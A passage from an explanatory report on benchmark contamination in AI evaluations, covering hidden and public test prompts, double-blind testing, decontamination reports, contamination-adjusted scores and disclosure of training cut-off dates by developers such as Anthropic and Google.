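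Keeping test questions out of training doesn't make the questions better. MLCommons warns that AILuminate's prompts are artificial and leave out several important hazards, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts.

The reserve prompts were new to Gemini, but it may have been trained on similar material. The demonstration prompts are public, so a developer could train a model on them or on similar ones. An enclave protects the hidden prompts during the test but doesn't affect what the model learned beforehand.

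Double-blind testing could help with selection. Because both sides must approve every run, the evaluator can count how many versions the developer has tried. Readers would benefit only if the two sides agreed to publish that number and every score.

### What developers could disclose

Developers could make all these safeguards easier to judge by publishing more about their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for routine decontamination reports, which describe how a developer searched for test questions and what it found. Anthropic's account for Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful example because Anthropic gives the filters' thresholds and admits that some AIME material got through. The account would be more useful if it also included the number of matching questions for each benchmark and the model's score without them.

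Qin and colleagues also want developers to publish scores adjusted for contamination. These scores need a clear explanation because they can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats recited questions, as ERNIE's did. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes another approach, in which an automatic auditor compares the model's SWE-bench repairs with the original ones and rates from 0 to 1 how likely each is to be memorized. Publishing results at several cut-offs would let readers see how much the score depends on the cut-off chosen.

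Training cut-off dates are easier to publish, but a single date may not cover all the training data. Anthropic gave a cut-off of March 2025 for the public web data used to train Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but it also used non-public data. A developer may also add newer material in the last stages of training. Evaluators who rely on new questions therefore need the latest date of the data used in each stage, including non-public data.

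Disclosure still varies between developers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, while Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data. Even from a detailed summary, readers can't tell whether a particular question was in the training data. Secure hardware might eventually help with that too by letting an outsider search the data for test questions while both sides keep their files secret.
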